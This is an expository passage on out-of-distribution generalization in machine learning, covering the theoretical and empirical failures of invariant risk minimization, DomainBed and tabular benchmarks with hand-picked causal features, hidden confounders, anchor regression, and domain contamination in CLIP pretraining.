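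Equal risks are the wrong goal when some domains are noisier than others. In the two training clinics, the smoking rule has squared errors of 10 and 20, while the ERM rule, which relies on coughing, has errors of 0.92 and 0.96. The REx objective is therefore lower for the ERM rule, however large $\beta$ is. IRMv1 handles this case because its penalty depends on whether the predictions could improve, not on how large the errors are.

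### Too few domains

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, analyse a model in which the label $y$ is +1 or −1 and produces two kinds of features:

$$z_c \sim \mathcal{N}(y\,\mu_c,\, \sigma_c^2 I), \qquad z_e \sim \mathcal{N}(y\,\mu_e,\, \sigma_e^2 I)$$

The invariant features $z_c$ have the same distribution given the label in every domain, while the mean and variance of the environmental features $z_e$ depend on the domain. When the inputs are a linear mixture of the invariant features and $d_e$ environmental features, the best solution of the IRM objective is the ideal invariant predictor only if there are more than $d_e$ training domains. With $d_e$ domains or fewer, some predictor that uses environmental features satisfies the IRM constraint and has a lower training risk than the ideal invariant predictor.

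Suppose, for example, that one feature describes an animal's shape and averages +1 for cows and −1 for camels in every country. Two other features describe how green and how wet the ground is. For cows, greenness averages 3 in the first country and 1 in the second, while wetness averages 1 in the first and 3 in the second. The averages for camels have the opposite signs. The noise in every feature has variance 1.

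Greenness and wetness both vary between the countries, but their sum averages 4 for cows in both. The best final step for this sum is therefore the same in both countries, which makes the sum an invariant predictor. It is right 99.8% of the time, compared with 84% for the shape, so minimizing the IRM objective selects the sum. In a country where cows stand on dry sand and the signs are reversed, the sum's accuracy is 0.2%.

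A third training country with averages of 2 and 1 would rule this predictor out, since the sum there is 3. Two environmental features therefore require three countries, and a hundred require 101. Photographs probably contain far more than a hundred, so the condition is hard to meet. The theorem already assumes unlimited examples from each domain, so collecting more photographs from the same countries would not help.

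### Invariant only near the training data

For nonlinear models, Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that appears invariant on the training domains but behaves like ERM elsewhere. They draw a ball around the average environmental features of each class in each training domain, large enough to contain almost all of the examples. The representation keeps only the invariant features for examples inside the balls and keeps all features for examples outside them, where the final classifier uses the environmental features as ERM would.

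This barely raises the penalty, because so few training examples lie outside the balls. With 1,000 environmental features and one reasonable choice of radius, the fraction is below one in $10^{54}$. But if the environmental features in a new domain are far enough from those in training, nearly all of its examples lie outside the balls. If the correlation with the label is also reversed strongly enough, the predictor is wrong on more than about 97% of them. Rosenfeld and colleagues extend these results to REx and similar objectives.

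The theorem proves that such a predictor exists and has a nearly perfect score, so a low value of the IRM objective alone cannot provide a general guarantee for nonlinear models. It does not show that gradient descent would find this predictor, and on Colored MNIST the network found a much better one. Rosenfeld and colleagues point out that the training domains could cover the space of possible domains well enough to prevent the failure, but then ERM should also do well.

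### The gap between IRM and IRMv1

These failures affect even the ideal objective. In *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) found another failure, which comes from fixing the final step as a single number. They reduce Colored MNIST to two inputs, one for the digit and one for the colour, each +1 or −1. In their example, the digit disagrees with the label 10% of the time in every domain. The colour disagrees 20% and 25% of the time in the two training domains and 90% of the time in the test domain.

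The ideal IRM predictor ignores the colour and outputs 0.8 or −0.8, the average label given the digit. IRM with a linear final step, which IRMv1 approximates, produces a different predictor. The table shows its outputs for images whose digit indicates the label +1.

| | Average label, first domain | Average label, second domain | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour agrees with digit | 0.946 | 0.929 | 0.956 |
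| Colour disagrees with digit | 0.385 | 0.500 | 0.294 |

The output is too high when digit and colour agree and too low when they disagree. In each domain, these errors cancel in the derivative that IRMv1 penalizes, so multiplying all the outputs by a common factor would not reduce the risk. But a more flexible final step could correct the two outputs separately, and the corrections needed would differ between domains. The predictor is therefore not invariant by the original definition. Training with IRMv1 selects it over the ideal predictor because its training loss is lower.

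In the test domain, its loss is 0.38, compared with 0.28 for ERM and 0.18 for the ideal predictor. All three predict the label that the digit indicates and would classify 90% of the images correctly, so the extra loss comes from the model's confidence in its predictions. Kamath and colleagues prove that this kind of failure can persist even with infinitely many training domains.

With finite data, an exact invariance constraint could reject even a truly invariant feature, because the best final prediction step will usually differ slightly between two random samples. *A call for better unit testing for invariant risk minimisation* (Xiao and Madhyastha, 2021) also reports that small changes to the optimal regression could make IRMv1 unstable and worse than ERM in new domains.

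### Linear unit tests

Colored MNIST mixes the difficulty of finding an invariance with the difficulty of recognizing digits. Aubin, Słowik and colleagues (2021), in *Linear unit-tests for invariance discovery*, remove the second difficulty. Their group included three of the inventors of IRM. They designed three small problems that a linear model can solve, each with five invariant and five spurious inputs:

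- **Causes and effects:** The smoking model with more variables. The noise in the label differs between domains.
- **Cows and camels:** The animal's features always reveal the right answer but are a hundredth the size of the background features. The background matches the animal in 95%, 97% and 99% of cases in the three training domains.
- **Small margin:** The invariant features separate the classes by a small gap. The spurious features separate them by a larger one, but in a different direction in each domain.

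Each problem also has a scrambled version, in which a fixed rotation mixes all ten inputs. In the test data, the researchers shuffled the spurious features among the examples, so only a model that ignores those features can do well.

The comparison covers ERM, IRMv1 and two other methods. AND-mask changes a weight only if its gradient has the same sign in most domains. Inter-environmental gradient alignment (IGA) penalizes differences between the domains' gradients. The oracle in the table is ERM trained on data in which the spurious features are shuffled. Each number in the table is an average over three domains.

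| Test | ERM | IRMv1 | AND-mask | IGA | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causes and effects (squared error) | 13.4 | 11.2 | 10.6 | 17.5 | 10.4 |
| Scrambled | 13.3 | 11.1 | 11.2 | 17.7 | 10.5 |
| Cows and camels (error rate) | 42% | 45% | 44% | 45% | 0% |
| Scrambled | 45% | 45% | 45% | 45% | 0% |
| Small margin (error rate) | 48% | 49% | 34% | 47% | 0% |
| Scrambled | 48% | 49% | 47% | 48% | 0% |

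No method passed all the tests. IRMv1 and AND-mask came close to the oracle only on the causes-and-effects test. On the cows-and-camels test, the methods did little better than a rule based only on the background, which would have an error of about 45%, so they had learned almost nothing about the animals. A model needs very large weights to use the small animal features, and the background leaves so little training error that an invariance penalty provides almost no training signal.

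More domains helped on some problems. On the small-margin test, IRMv1 and AND-mask approached the best possible error with about six domains, one more than the number of spurious features, which matches the threshold of Rosenfeld and colleagues. IRMv1 did equally well on the scrambled version, but AND-mask failed there because its rule depends on which weights correspond to which inputs. On cows and camels, ERM did better than both at every number of domains tested, up to ten.

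### Proposed repairs

Some repairs change how the learner searches for an invariant predictor. *Invariant Risk Minimization Games* (2020) replaces the two-level problem with a game. According to Lu and colleagues, the equilibria of this game correspond exactly to the invariant predictors for the training domains, even for nonlinear models. This addresses the gap that Kamath and colleagues found, but does not ensure that the predictors work in new domains.

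*The Missing Invariance Principle Found* (2022) proposes a "reciprocal twin" of IRM, called MRI, which reverses the roles of features and label in the invariance condition. On one variant of Colored MNIST, the best version of MRI had a test loss of 0.29, compared with 0.47 for the best version of IRMv1, 0.73 for ERM and 0.24 for the oracle. Another version of IRMv1 had a loss of 0.69 in both training and test, which is the loss from giving both labels a probability of 50% for every image. The penalty had apparently made the model ignore its input.

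Other fixes add assumptions about the data. If the invariant features completely determine the label, adding a spurious feature to the representation does not change the expected label, so the IRM constraint can't exclude that feature. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026) describes a remedy that Ahuja and colleagues proposed in 2021, an information bottleneck that limits how much information the representation retains. The bottleneck favours dropping the spurious feature, though it could also favour a simple spurious feature over a complicated invariant one.

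*Provable Domain Generalization via Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery* (2022) directly estimates the invariant part of the feature space, using a model similar to that of Rosenfeld and colleagues. The small-margin test violated an assumption of one of the paper's two algorithms, so the researchers built modified versions that satisfied it. Good results on those versions are little evidence of how well the algorithm works on data that violate the assumption.

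For nonlinear models, Lu and colleagues try to recover the hidden variables behind the data, then identify which of them cause the label, and train a classifier on those alone. They prove that this generalizes if the hidden variables, given the label and the domain, follow a distribution from a broad family (the exponential family), there are no hidden confounders, and the process that turns hidden variables into data is the same in every domain. A new camera that alters every photograph would violate the last condition.

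Wang, Lai and Zhong (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization for Total Variation Based Invariant Risk Minimization*, work on the choice of $\lambda$. They build on a version of IRM that averages the absolute size of the gradient before squaring it, and let $\lambda$ depend on the representation:

$$\min_{\Phi} \Big\{ \mathbb{E}_w[R(w \circ \Phi)] + \max_{\Psi}\, \lambda(\Psi, \Phi)\, \big(\mathbb{E}_w[\,|\nabla_w R(w \circ \Phi)|\,]\big)^2 \Big\}$$

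Training alternates between adjusting $\Phi$ to reduce the whole expression and adjusting the parameters $\Psi$ to make the penalty as large as possible. Wang and colleagues report that this method beats the version with a fixed $\lambda$ in most of their experiments. They also prove that the alternation converges with suitable step sizes, but convergence does not guarantee that the result is invariant in new domains.

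Changing the penalty cannot make up for uninformative training domains. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026), which applies IRM to text, states the underlying assumption that spurious correlations must vary across the training domains while the useful ones stay the same. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) likewise warns that a spurious feature can look invariant if the domains do not vary the right factors. For example, none of these objectives would discourage a model from using the chest tube as a sign of a collapsed lung unless some training hospital took X-rays before treatment.

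## Do causal features and invariance methods help on real data?

On coloured digits, invariant risk minimization (IRM) closed most of the performance gap between ordinary training (ERM) and a network given no colour information. Photographs, medical records and census data are a harder test because they were not designed to contain a single spurious correlation that changes between domains.

### DomainBed

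Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, compared the methods under equal conditions. Teams proposing new algorithms had each used their own datasets, networks and tuning, so it was hard to tell whether a higher score came from the algorithm. Their testbed, DomainBed, contains seven image datasets. Two consist of handwritten digits, coloured in one and rotated in the other. PACS has photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same kinds of objects, and Office-Home and DomainNet also mix photographs with drawings. VLCS combines four photo collections, and Terra Incognita uses the camera-trap pictures of Beery and colleagues. In each experiment, the researchers trained a model on all but one of a dataset's domains and measured its accuracy on the one left out.

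Every algorithm has hyperparameters, which are settings that training itself does not adjust, such as the size of the gradient steps or the weight $\lambda$ on an invariance penalty. Researchers normally choose them by accuracy on validation data that resemble the test data. In this problem they have no such data, and some earlier papers did not mention how they had made the choice, so they may have used the test domain. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argue that an algorithm is incomplete until its inventors specify how to choose its hyperparameters without the test domain. They compared three ways of choosing:

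- Training-domain validation picks the setting with the highest accuracy on held-out examples from the training domains.
- Leave-one-domain-out validation trains several models, each without one of the training domains, and picks the setting with the highest average accuracy in the omitted domains.
- Test-domain validation uses labelled examples from the test domain. This is cheating, and they include it only as an oracle, to see how much a better choice could gain.

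The version published in 2021 reports results from 58,000 networks trained with 14 algorithms. The study tried 20 random settings for each algorithm and test domain, and the researchers repeated all of it three times with new random choices. The table gives the average accuracy over all seven datasets for five of the algorithms. CORAL matches the means and covariances of the features across domains.

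| Algorithm | Training-domain validation | Leave-one-domain-out | Test-domain validation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 66.6% | 63.2% | 68.7% |
| IRM | 65.4% | 62.0% | 66.9% |
| Group DRO | 64.8% | 62.7% | 67.9% |
| REx | 65.6% | 60.6% | 68.2% |
| CORAL | 67.5% | 65.0% | 69.2% |

CORAL beats ERM by 1.8 points with leave-one-domain-out validation, although Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz conclude that no algorithm beats ERM by more than one point. Their conclusion holds for two of the table's columns. None of the improvements over ERM was statistically significant. Replacing an 18-layer network with a 50-layer one raised ERM's accuracy by 3.7 points on the five datasets of photographs and drawings, far more than any change of algorithm in the table.

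Colored MNIST shows how much the method of model selection matters. In the two original training domains, a rule based on colour is right 80% and 90% of the time, while a rule based on the digit is right 75% of the time. Training-domain validation therefore selects the colour rule, which averages 85% accuracy against 75%. Holding out either training domain for validation gives the same result, because colour predicts the label well there too. Validation selects the digit rule only if it uses data from the test domain, where the colour rule is right 10% of the time.

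DomainBed takes each of the dataset's three domains in turn as the test domain. IRM averaged 52.0% and ERM 51.5% with training-domain validation, compared with 67.7% and 57.8% with test-domain validation. Some settings of IRM did produce a better predictor, but training-domain validation did not favor them. *Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization* (2022) suggests that the same problem lowers many methods' scores in DomainBed.

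The experimental setup also partly explains the near-tie with ERM. If the random search picks a penalty weight close to zero, the specialized algorithm becomes nearly identical to ERM, so even a harmful method can usually score close to ERM. Some of the tasks are also artificial. As Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz point out, anyone who wants to classify cartoons can label a few.

### PACS in 2026

More recent methods beat ERM on some of these datasets. *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (Nguyen, Tran and colleagues, 2026) reports the following accuracies on PACS, all with training-domain validation. ResNet-50 is the network from DomainBed, and DeiT-S is a newer transformer.

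| Method | Approach | Network | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| IRM | Same best final step in every domain | ResNet-50 | 81.1% |
| ERM | Ordinary training | ResNet-50 | 83.8% |
| Fishr | Similar variation in the gradients across domains | ResNet-50 | 85.5% |
| SAGM | Weights that can change slightly without raising the loss | ResNet-50 | 86.4% |
| ERM | Ordinary training | DeiT-S | 86.2% |
| GMoE | Several subnetworks (experts) and a router that chooses among them | DeiT-S | 87.3% |
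| MESSI | Experts, with features aligned only between some domains | DeiT-S | 90.9% |

IRM does worse than ERM mainly on sketches, where its accuracy is 71.1% against ERM's 77.1%. Fishr belongs to the same family as IRM and beats ERM, so invariance has some use here. But SAGM, the best ResNet-50 method, optimizes for a flat region of the loss, and using a different network with ERM helps almost as much.

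Differences of a point or two between papers mean little. In 2021, ERM with the same kind of network and the same selection rule scored 85.5% on PACS, 1.7 points more than in the 2026 table. IRM scored 83.5% in 2021, 2 points below ERM, which is similar to the gap in the 2026 table.

MESSI, the method of Nguyen and colleagues, assumes that some features are stable across a few domains but not all. Requiring invariance everywhere would discard them. In their ablation, an expert network without alignment reached 89.1%. Aligning the features of each class across all domains lowered this to 87.1%, while aligning them only across domains that shared an expert gave 89.0%. The full method reached 90.9%, but it also used training terms that made the router's assignments more decisive and spread the work among the experts, so selective alignment alone does not explain the gain.

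They also varied the number of training domains on digits with both rotations and colours, while keeping the total number of images fixed. With a weak alignment penalty, CORAL's accuracy peaked at 72.0% and fell to 69.4% with 17 domains. With a penalty 500 times as strong, it peaked at 67.7% and fell to 59.8%. Each added domain gives a learner more evidence about which correlations change, but also adds a constraint on the features.

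### Sixteen tasks with known features

IRM's poor results on photographs could be due to the algorithm, because nobody knows whether it found the causal features. Nastl and Hardt avoided this problem by choosing the features by hand. Their 16 tasks use tables in which each column has a meaning, such as age or occupation. The models predict, for example, whether someone has a high income, votes, or dies in intensive care. Each task has a natural shift between the training and test data. For example, the income models are trained on other parts of the United States and tested on New England, and the unemployment models are tested on people without a high-school diploma.

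For each task, Nastl and Hardt consulted published research, government sources and a medical practitioner, then sorted the features by their relation to the label. They classified a feature as causal if it almost certainly affects the label and the reverse is hard to argue for. The arguably causal set adds features that plausibly affect the label and features that both affect the label and are affected by it. A feature is anticausal if the label almost certainly affects it and the reverse is hard to argue for.

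Their diabetes task has 25 features and uses racial groups as domains.

| Group | Features |
|---|---|
| Causal (4) | Education, former smoking, sex, marital status |
| Arguably causal (13 more) | Includes obesity, current smoking, diet, alcohol, exercise, mental health, use of health care |
| Anticausal (6) | High blood pressure, high cholesterol, heart disease, heart attack, stroke, health insurance |

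Obesity is only arguably causal because insulin treatment can also make people gain weight. Health insurance is classed as anticausal on the reasoning that the cost of treatment encourages diabetics to get insurance. Other researchers might classify some of these features differently.

Nastl and Hardt then trained 42,000 models, including tree ensembles, neural networks and methods designed for distribution shift, and selected among them by validation accuracy in the training domain. In all 16 tasks, the models trained on all the features had the highest accuracy both inside and outside the training domain, up to error bars. Models trained on the arguably causal features also did better than those trained on the causal features in all 16 tasks.

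In seven of the 16 tasks, accuracy dropped significantly less in a new domain with all the features than with only the causal ones, although one might expect causal models to start lower but lose less. The causal features had a smaller drop only for hospital mortality, where the model simply predicted the more common label. Causal models essentially did nothing more than predict the more common label in seven of the 16 tasks.

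More surprisingly, adding anticausal features to the causal or arguably causal ones improved accuracy in the new domain in all five tasks that had them. Models using only anticausal features did no better than a constant prediction in the training domain, and in two of the tasks they did extremely badly outside it.

A weak feature can be informative without improving accuracy on its own, which may explain part of this. Suppose 12% of people have diabetes and high blood pressure multiplies the odds by 2.5. Someone with high blood pressure then has a 25% chance of diabetes, so a model that uses only blood pressure still predicts "no". But if a person's weight and diet already put the chance at 40%, high blood pressure raises it to about 63%, and the prediction changes to "yes".

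On the eight tasks with enough training domains for IRM, REx and three related methods, none of these methods beat standard models that used only the arguably causal features. Algorithms that search for causes automatically rarely found any. Invariant causal prediction returned features in one task out of six. Another algorithm listed the number of weeks worked in the past year as a cause of unemployment, though the number of weeks worked is more plausibly a result.

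Because sorting features by causal status involves judgment, Nastl and Hardt repeated the analysis with single features removed from the causal set or added to the arguably causal one. They also tried 500 random subsets of features per task, for a total of 460,000 extra models. Almost none beat the models that used all the features. The exception was the task of predicting whether students in an online course answer a problem correctly, with different schools as domains. Some models did better on it without the feature that records which skill the problem tests, such as rounding. That feature is about as clearly causal as any in the study, so the exception does not support selecting causal features either.

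### Why the theorem survives

The worst-case theorem concerns the highest error over a very large family of domains, and Nastl and Hardt measured accuracy in one new domain per task. A predictor can win in that domain and still be the worse choice in some other domain that the theorem covers. The theorem also requires data on all the label's causes and a stable mechanism, and the causal sets surely omit some causes. (A diabetes model with no information about weight or genes is missing a lot.)

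Causal mechanisms in society are also not always stable. Nastl and Hardt mention that smaller classes improved teaching in Tennessee but did much less in California. Knowing that class size is a cause is therefore not enough to predict how large its effect will be in another state.

They also suggest that using all the features could work because the domains may contain the same kinds of people in different proportions. If people with identical features have the same chance of the label in every domain (covariate shift on the full set of features), the best predictor from all the features is also the same in every domain, and a flexible model with enough data will come close to it. This assumption fails if, among people with identical features, the chance of being in a domain depends on the label, as it would if one hospital admitted only the sicker of two otherwise similar patients.

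### Hidden confounders that shift

Reddy and colleagues (ICLR 2026) instead blame hidden confounders whose distribution changes between domains. In their illustration, the label rises with the input within every domain but falls with it in a regression on the pooled data, a reversal known as Simpson's paradox.

A version with three hospitals shows how it happens. Let $U$ be the severity of the disease, which nobody recorded, and suppose it is 2, 6 and 10 at the three hospitals. Patients get a dose $X$ equal to the severity plus some variation with variance 1. Their health afterwards is

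$$Y = 20 + X - 2U$$

Within a hospital, each extra unit of the drug improves health by one unit. But hospitals with sicker patients give more of the drug, so the average doses at the three hospitals are 2, 6 and 10, and the average health scores are 18, 14 and 10. A regression on the pooled data has a slope of −0.83.

At a fourth hospital with severity 14, a patient who gets a dose of 13 ends up with a health score of 5, and one who gets 15 ends up with 7. The pooled rule predicts 8.2 and 6.5, which puts them in the wrong order. Searching for an invariant predictor does not help, because the expected health at a given dose differs between hospitals. Reddy and colleagues report that IRM, REx and group DRO also got the trend backwards in their experiment.

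Giving the model information about the domain does help. At each hospital the average dose equals the severity, so the rule "20 plus the dose minus twice the hospital's average dose" is exactly right at all four. In Reddy and colleagues' noisier experiment, summaries of each domain's inputs recovered the correct trend, and a proxy for the confounder (a recorded variable that carries information about it) improved the predictions further. But summarizing the inputs requires a batch of unlabelled data from the new hospital, which strict out-of-distribution generalization does not allow.

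*Scalable Out-of-Distribution Robustness in the Presence of Unobserved Confounders* (Prashant, Khatami and colleagues, 2025) studies the same kind of shift. According to Reddy and colleagues, its method trains a separate expert for each value of the confounder. The method needs a discrete proxy, and every confounder value in the new domain must have appeared in training, so it would not cover the fourth hospital.

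Reddy and colleagues also break down how much a prediction $\hat{Y}$ reveals about the label. With $\Phi$ for the model's features, $E$ for the domain and $I$ for mutual information,

$$I(Y;\hat{Y}) = I(\Phi;Y \mid E) - \tfrac{1}{2}I(\Phi;E \mid Y) + \tfrac{1}{2}I(Y;E) + \tfrac{1}{2}I(\Phi;E) - \tfrac{1}{2}I(Y;E \mid \Phi) - I(\Phi;Y \mid \hat{Y})$$

The term $I(\Phi;Y \mid E)$ measures the information the features carry about the label within a domain, and $I(\Phi;Y \mid \hat{Y})$ measures the information about the label that the features contain but the prediction does not use. The four terms with a factor of ½ measure different kinds of shift. Reddy and colleagues argue that these four cancel when a hidden confounder affects both input and label and causation between the two runs in only one direction. Learning would then amount to using as much information as possible within each domain.

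The formula is correct, but the cancellation does not hold in general. Suppose one hospital has only severely ill patients, who all get a high dose and stay ill, and an equally large one has only mildly ill patients, who all get a low dose and recover. Across the two hospitals, dose predicts outcome perfectly, so they share one bit of information. Within each hospital they share zero bits, because neither varies. The four shift terms therefore add up to one bit, not zero. The example with the reversed trend does not depend on the cancellation, so it still shows that domain-specific relations can be necessary.

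The evidence that real data have this problem is weaker. Reddy and colleagues estimated each kind of shift for eight of the tasks that Nastl and Hardt used, and found all of them present. But their estimates of concept shift, $I(Y;E \mid X)$, are between 1.9 and 2.1 for seven of the eight tasks. These estimates cannot be right, because binary labels carry at most one bit. Even accurate estimates would not identify a hidden confounder, because a change in a state's rules can produce the same shifts.

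Their accuracy figures are more informative. The table gives averages outside the training domain for each feature set. XGBoost combines many small decision trees.

| Method | Causal | Arguably causal | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 69.9% | 76.7% | 77.0% |
| Plain neural network | 69.7% | 73.8% | 73.3% |
| Group DRO | 69.6% | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| IRM | 61.2% | 63.0% | 64.9% |
| REx | 56.6% | 63.5% | 63.1% |

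Most of the gain comes from adding the arguably causal features to the causal ones. Adding the rest helps two methods and slightly hurts three. These results are averages over five random hyperparameter settings. The lack of tuning probably hurts IRM and REx most, since they depend heavily on the penalty weight. A separate comparison in *When Shifts Happen*, conference slides by Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues, gives different figures but the same order, with 80.9% for the plain network, 79.6% for group DRO and 65.5% for IRM.

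### Between the causal and the full predictor

If shifts are real but limited, the best predictor may use non-causal features with less weight than ERM gives them. Anchor regression, which Rothenhäusler and colleagues introduced in 2021, makes that weight adjustable. Zuo and Wang (2026), in *Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection*, describe it as a trade-off between robustness and accuracy that uses external "anchor" variables. The anchors can simply be the domain labels. The method then chooses a linear predictor $f$ to minimize the average over domains of

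$$\mathrm{Var}_e\big(Y - f(X)\big) + \gamma\,\big(\mathbb{E}_e[Y - f(X)]\big)^2$$

The first part is the variance of the errors within a domain. The second is the square of the average error in that domain, which is large if the predictor is systematically too high or too low. With $\gamma = 1$ the two parts add up to the ordinary squared error, so the method reduces to ERM. A larger $\gamma$ penalizes features that shift the predictions from one domain to another.

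The farmer estimates plant mass from rainfall, with an error variance of 10, and from a satellite image, but haze now shifts all the satellite readings in a region by the same amount. The shifts have a mean of zero and a mean square of 5 across the training regions, and the readings also have noise with variance 5. The best weight on the satellite reading is $10/(15 + 5\gamma)$, which is 0.5 for ERM and 0.2 for $\gamma = 7$. The table gives the squared error in new regions.

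| Squared shift from haze | ERM ($\gamma = 1$) | Anchor regression ($\gamma = 7$) | Rainfall alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, as in training | 5.0 | 6.8 | 10 |
| 35 | 12.5 | 8.0 | 10 |
| 500 | 128.8 | 26.6 | 10 |

ERM has the lowest error when the new region resembles the training regions, the causal rule does under extreme haze, and anchor regression does in between. Setting $\gamma$ to 7 prepares the model for squared shifts seven times as large as those in training, but we can't tell from the training data whether 7 is the right value.

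### Using unstable features when they can be trusted

Another approach is to decide separately in each new domain how to use the unstable features. In 2023, Eastwood and colleagues proposed having the stable part of the model label the new, unlabelled examples, then using these imperfect labels (pseudo-labels) to learn how the unstable features relate to the true label there.

In the earlier collapsed-lung example, signs in the lung are right in 80% of cases everywhere, while the chest tube is right in a fraction $q$ of cases that depends on the hospital. If the two are independent given the diagnosis, they agree in a fraction

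$$0.8q + 0.2(1-q) = 0.2 + 0.6q$$

of cases. A new hospital can measure this agreement without a single diagnosis. If it is 74%, then $q$ is 90% and the tube is worth using. If the hospital takes its X-rays before treatment, nobody has a tube, the agreement is 50% and the model should ignore the tube. The method depends on that independence. If tubes were more common among patients with obvious signs in the lung, the agreement would make the tube look more reliable than it is. Reddy and colleagues also note that, on a medical dataset not designed for the method, ERM remained competitive with it.

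Zuo and Wang deal with the case in which some causes of the label are missing from the data. In farming terms, their main example has the equations

$$H := S + R + N_H, \qquad B := S - R + N_B$$

where $H$ is the harvest, $S$ the quality of the soil, which nobody measured, and $R$ the rainfall. $B$ is a count of butterflies, which good soil raises and rain lowers. Soil, rainfall and the two noise terms are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. Butterflies do not cause the harvest, but they reveal something about the soil.

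The best prediction is $R$ using rainfall alone and $1.5\,R + 0.5\,B$ using both rainfall and butterflies. The table shows how these rules perform when a farmer learns them in ordinary conditions and applies them elsewhere.

| Change in the new region | Squared error, rainfall alone | Squared error, rainfall and butterflies |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 1.5 |
| Soil better by 2 on average | 6 | 2.5 |
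| Extra noise of variance 4 in the butterfly count | 2 | 2.5 |
| Extra noise of variance 16 in the butterfly count | 2 | 5.5 |

The best set of features varies by region. The purely causal predictor degrades most when the hidden cause shifts, because its features carry no information about the change, but it is safer when the proxy for that cause becomes unreliable.

Zuo and Wang's method, environment-adaptive covariate selection, learns from many training domains which set of covariates works under which conditions, then uses a new domain's unlabelled inputs to choose a set for it. Here it could compare the variances of $B$ and $R$. Extra noise in the count raises the variance of $B$ but not that of $R$, and the farmer should drop the butterflies once the difference exceeds 4.

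Unlabelled inputs are not always enough to tell which change has occurred. Suppose the average butterfly count is 2 higher than usual and nothing else about the inputs has changed. Using the count cuts the error from 6 to 2.5 if the soil is better, but raises it from 2 to 2.5 if only the way of counting has changed. The unlabelled data look the same in both cases, and Zuo and Wang acknowledge that no summary of the inputs can then settle whether to use the count.

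They report lower errors than with fixed feature sets in simulations and two applications, though the gain on census income was small. In the other application, bicycle sharing, a method that accepts only invariant features predicted the average in every case.

### What the benchmarks can settle

Defenders of invariance can reply that most benchmarks contain few shifts that make a spurious correlation harmful, as Salaudeen and colleagues argued in their audit. Nastl and Hardt say it is up to proponents of causal methods to provide real datasets on which these methods succeed, and they name two promising cases.

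One is a model meant to identify pneumonia patients who could safely stay at home. In its training data, from 78 hospitals, patients with asthma were less likely to die than others because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care. They would get no such care at home, so the correlation would probably reverse. Removing non-causal features would not fix this harmful shift, because asthma does affect survival, partly by changing the treatment. A model has to represent that treatment to predict what happens without it.

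In the other case, researchers trained models on intensive-care records from 2001 and 2002. The models' accuracy fell sharply when the hospital changed its record system in 2008, but held up well when the researchers first grouped different measurements of the same bodily quantity. This supports the causal approach if those groups correspond to real causes, but the result may only show that the new system had renamed the columns.

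Bad optimization and bad model selection may explain why IRM does poorly in DomainBed, but not why hand-picked causal features do poorly in the 16 tabular tasks. Anticausal features helped in all five tasks, so their correlations with the label had not changed enough in those domains to make them harmful on balance.

The theory of mild shifts and the complaint about benchmarks both predict that outcome, so it doesn't favor either one. The two are also compatible, since limited shifts explain why the full predictor wins, and the selection of datasets may explain why researchers keep encountering limited shifts. To find out how common harmful shifts are in practice, researchers would have to collect domains without first checking which method wins in them. A benchmark that includes only cases where ERM fails could not show how common those cases are.

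Missing causes, shifting confounders and changed mechanisms are harder to separate, because each can make the relation between the recorded causes and the label differ between domains. Labelled data can reveal that difference without revealing its source. Reddy and colleagues asked the language model GPT-4o to suggest hidden confounders, and for food stamps it proposed each state's economic policies. Adding those policies to the data as features would test this suggestion. If households with the same features and policies then had the same chance of receiving food stamps in every state, the policies would account for the shift.

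## Distribution shift in models pretrained on web-scale data

A test on a new domain measures out-of-distribution generalization only if the model hasn't already been trained on that domain. When researchers train a network from scratch, they can ensure this by leaving the test domain out of the training data. But many teams now start with a model pretrained on much of the web and fine-tune it on a few domains. Suppose they fine-tune CLIP on photographs, paintings and cartoons, then test it on sketches. Its pretraining data probably included many sketches, perhaps even some of the test images, a problem researchers call domain contamination. CLIP's accuracy may then come from what it learned about sketches in pretraining rather than from an ability to handle unfamiliar kinds of pictures.

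### Images that CLIP had already learned

Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2025), in *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, studied how much scores on five DomainBed datasets depend on pretraining. Their CLIP model was pretrained on LAION-400M, about 400 million captioned images from the web. For each test image, they found the most similar LAION-400M image. The similarity between the two images only weakly predicted whether a fine-tuned model would classify the test image correctly.

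A much better predictor was how strongly CLIP already associated the image with its class. CLIP turns both images and captions into vectors. It can classify a picture without any fine-tuning (zero-shot) by choosing the class whose caption, such as "a photo of a dog", has the most similar vector. The alignment score of an image $I$ is the cosine similarity between its vector and that of the caption $T$ for the correct class:

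$$\mathrm{alignment}(I,T) = \frac{\langle f_I(I),\, f_T(T)\rangle}{\|f_I(I)\|\,\|f_T(T)\|}$$

Teterwak and colleagues computed this score before fine-tuning. After fine-tuning, accuracy was close to perfect on images with high scores but could be almost zero on those with low scores.

They then split the test images at a score of 0.21, roughly where accuracy began to rise. They discarded images below 0.15, because too many were mislabeled, and images above 0.4, which often contained the class name as text. The table gives average accuracy over the five datasets. MIRO keeps the network's features close to those of the pretrained model, and CLIPood does the same for the network's weights and outputs. MPA averages the network's parameters throughout training.

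| Method | Well aligned | Poorly aligned | All images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP without fine-tuning | 79.0% | 48.1% | 71.5% |
| ERM | 71.1% | 47.0% | 65.5% |
| CORAL | 70.6% | 45.8% | 65.0% |
| MIRO | 81.7% | 52.4% | 75.0% |
| MIRO with MPA | 84.1% | 57.2% | 77.7% |
| CLIPood | 84.7% | 57.1% | 78.1% |
| Trained on the target domain too | 91.0% | 75.8% | 86.8% |

Ordinary fine-tuning made CLIP worse, and CORAL, which aligns features across domains, did not help. The methods that clearly beat ERM all keep the model near its pretrained state or average its parameters.

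Part of the drop in accuracy on poorly aligned images comes from how alignment is scored. The score uses the correct label, so a low score often means that the pretrained model misclassifies the image. These images are also harder in general, partly because many show a small object in a busy scene. Even the model trained on the target domain is 15 points less accurate on them.

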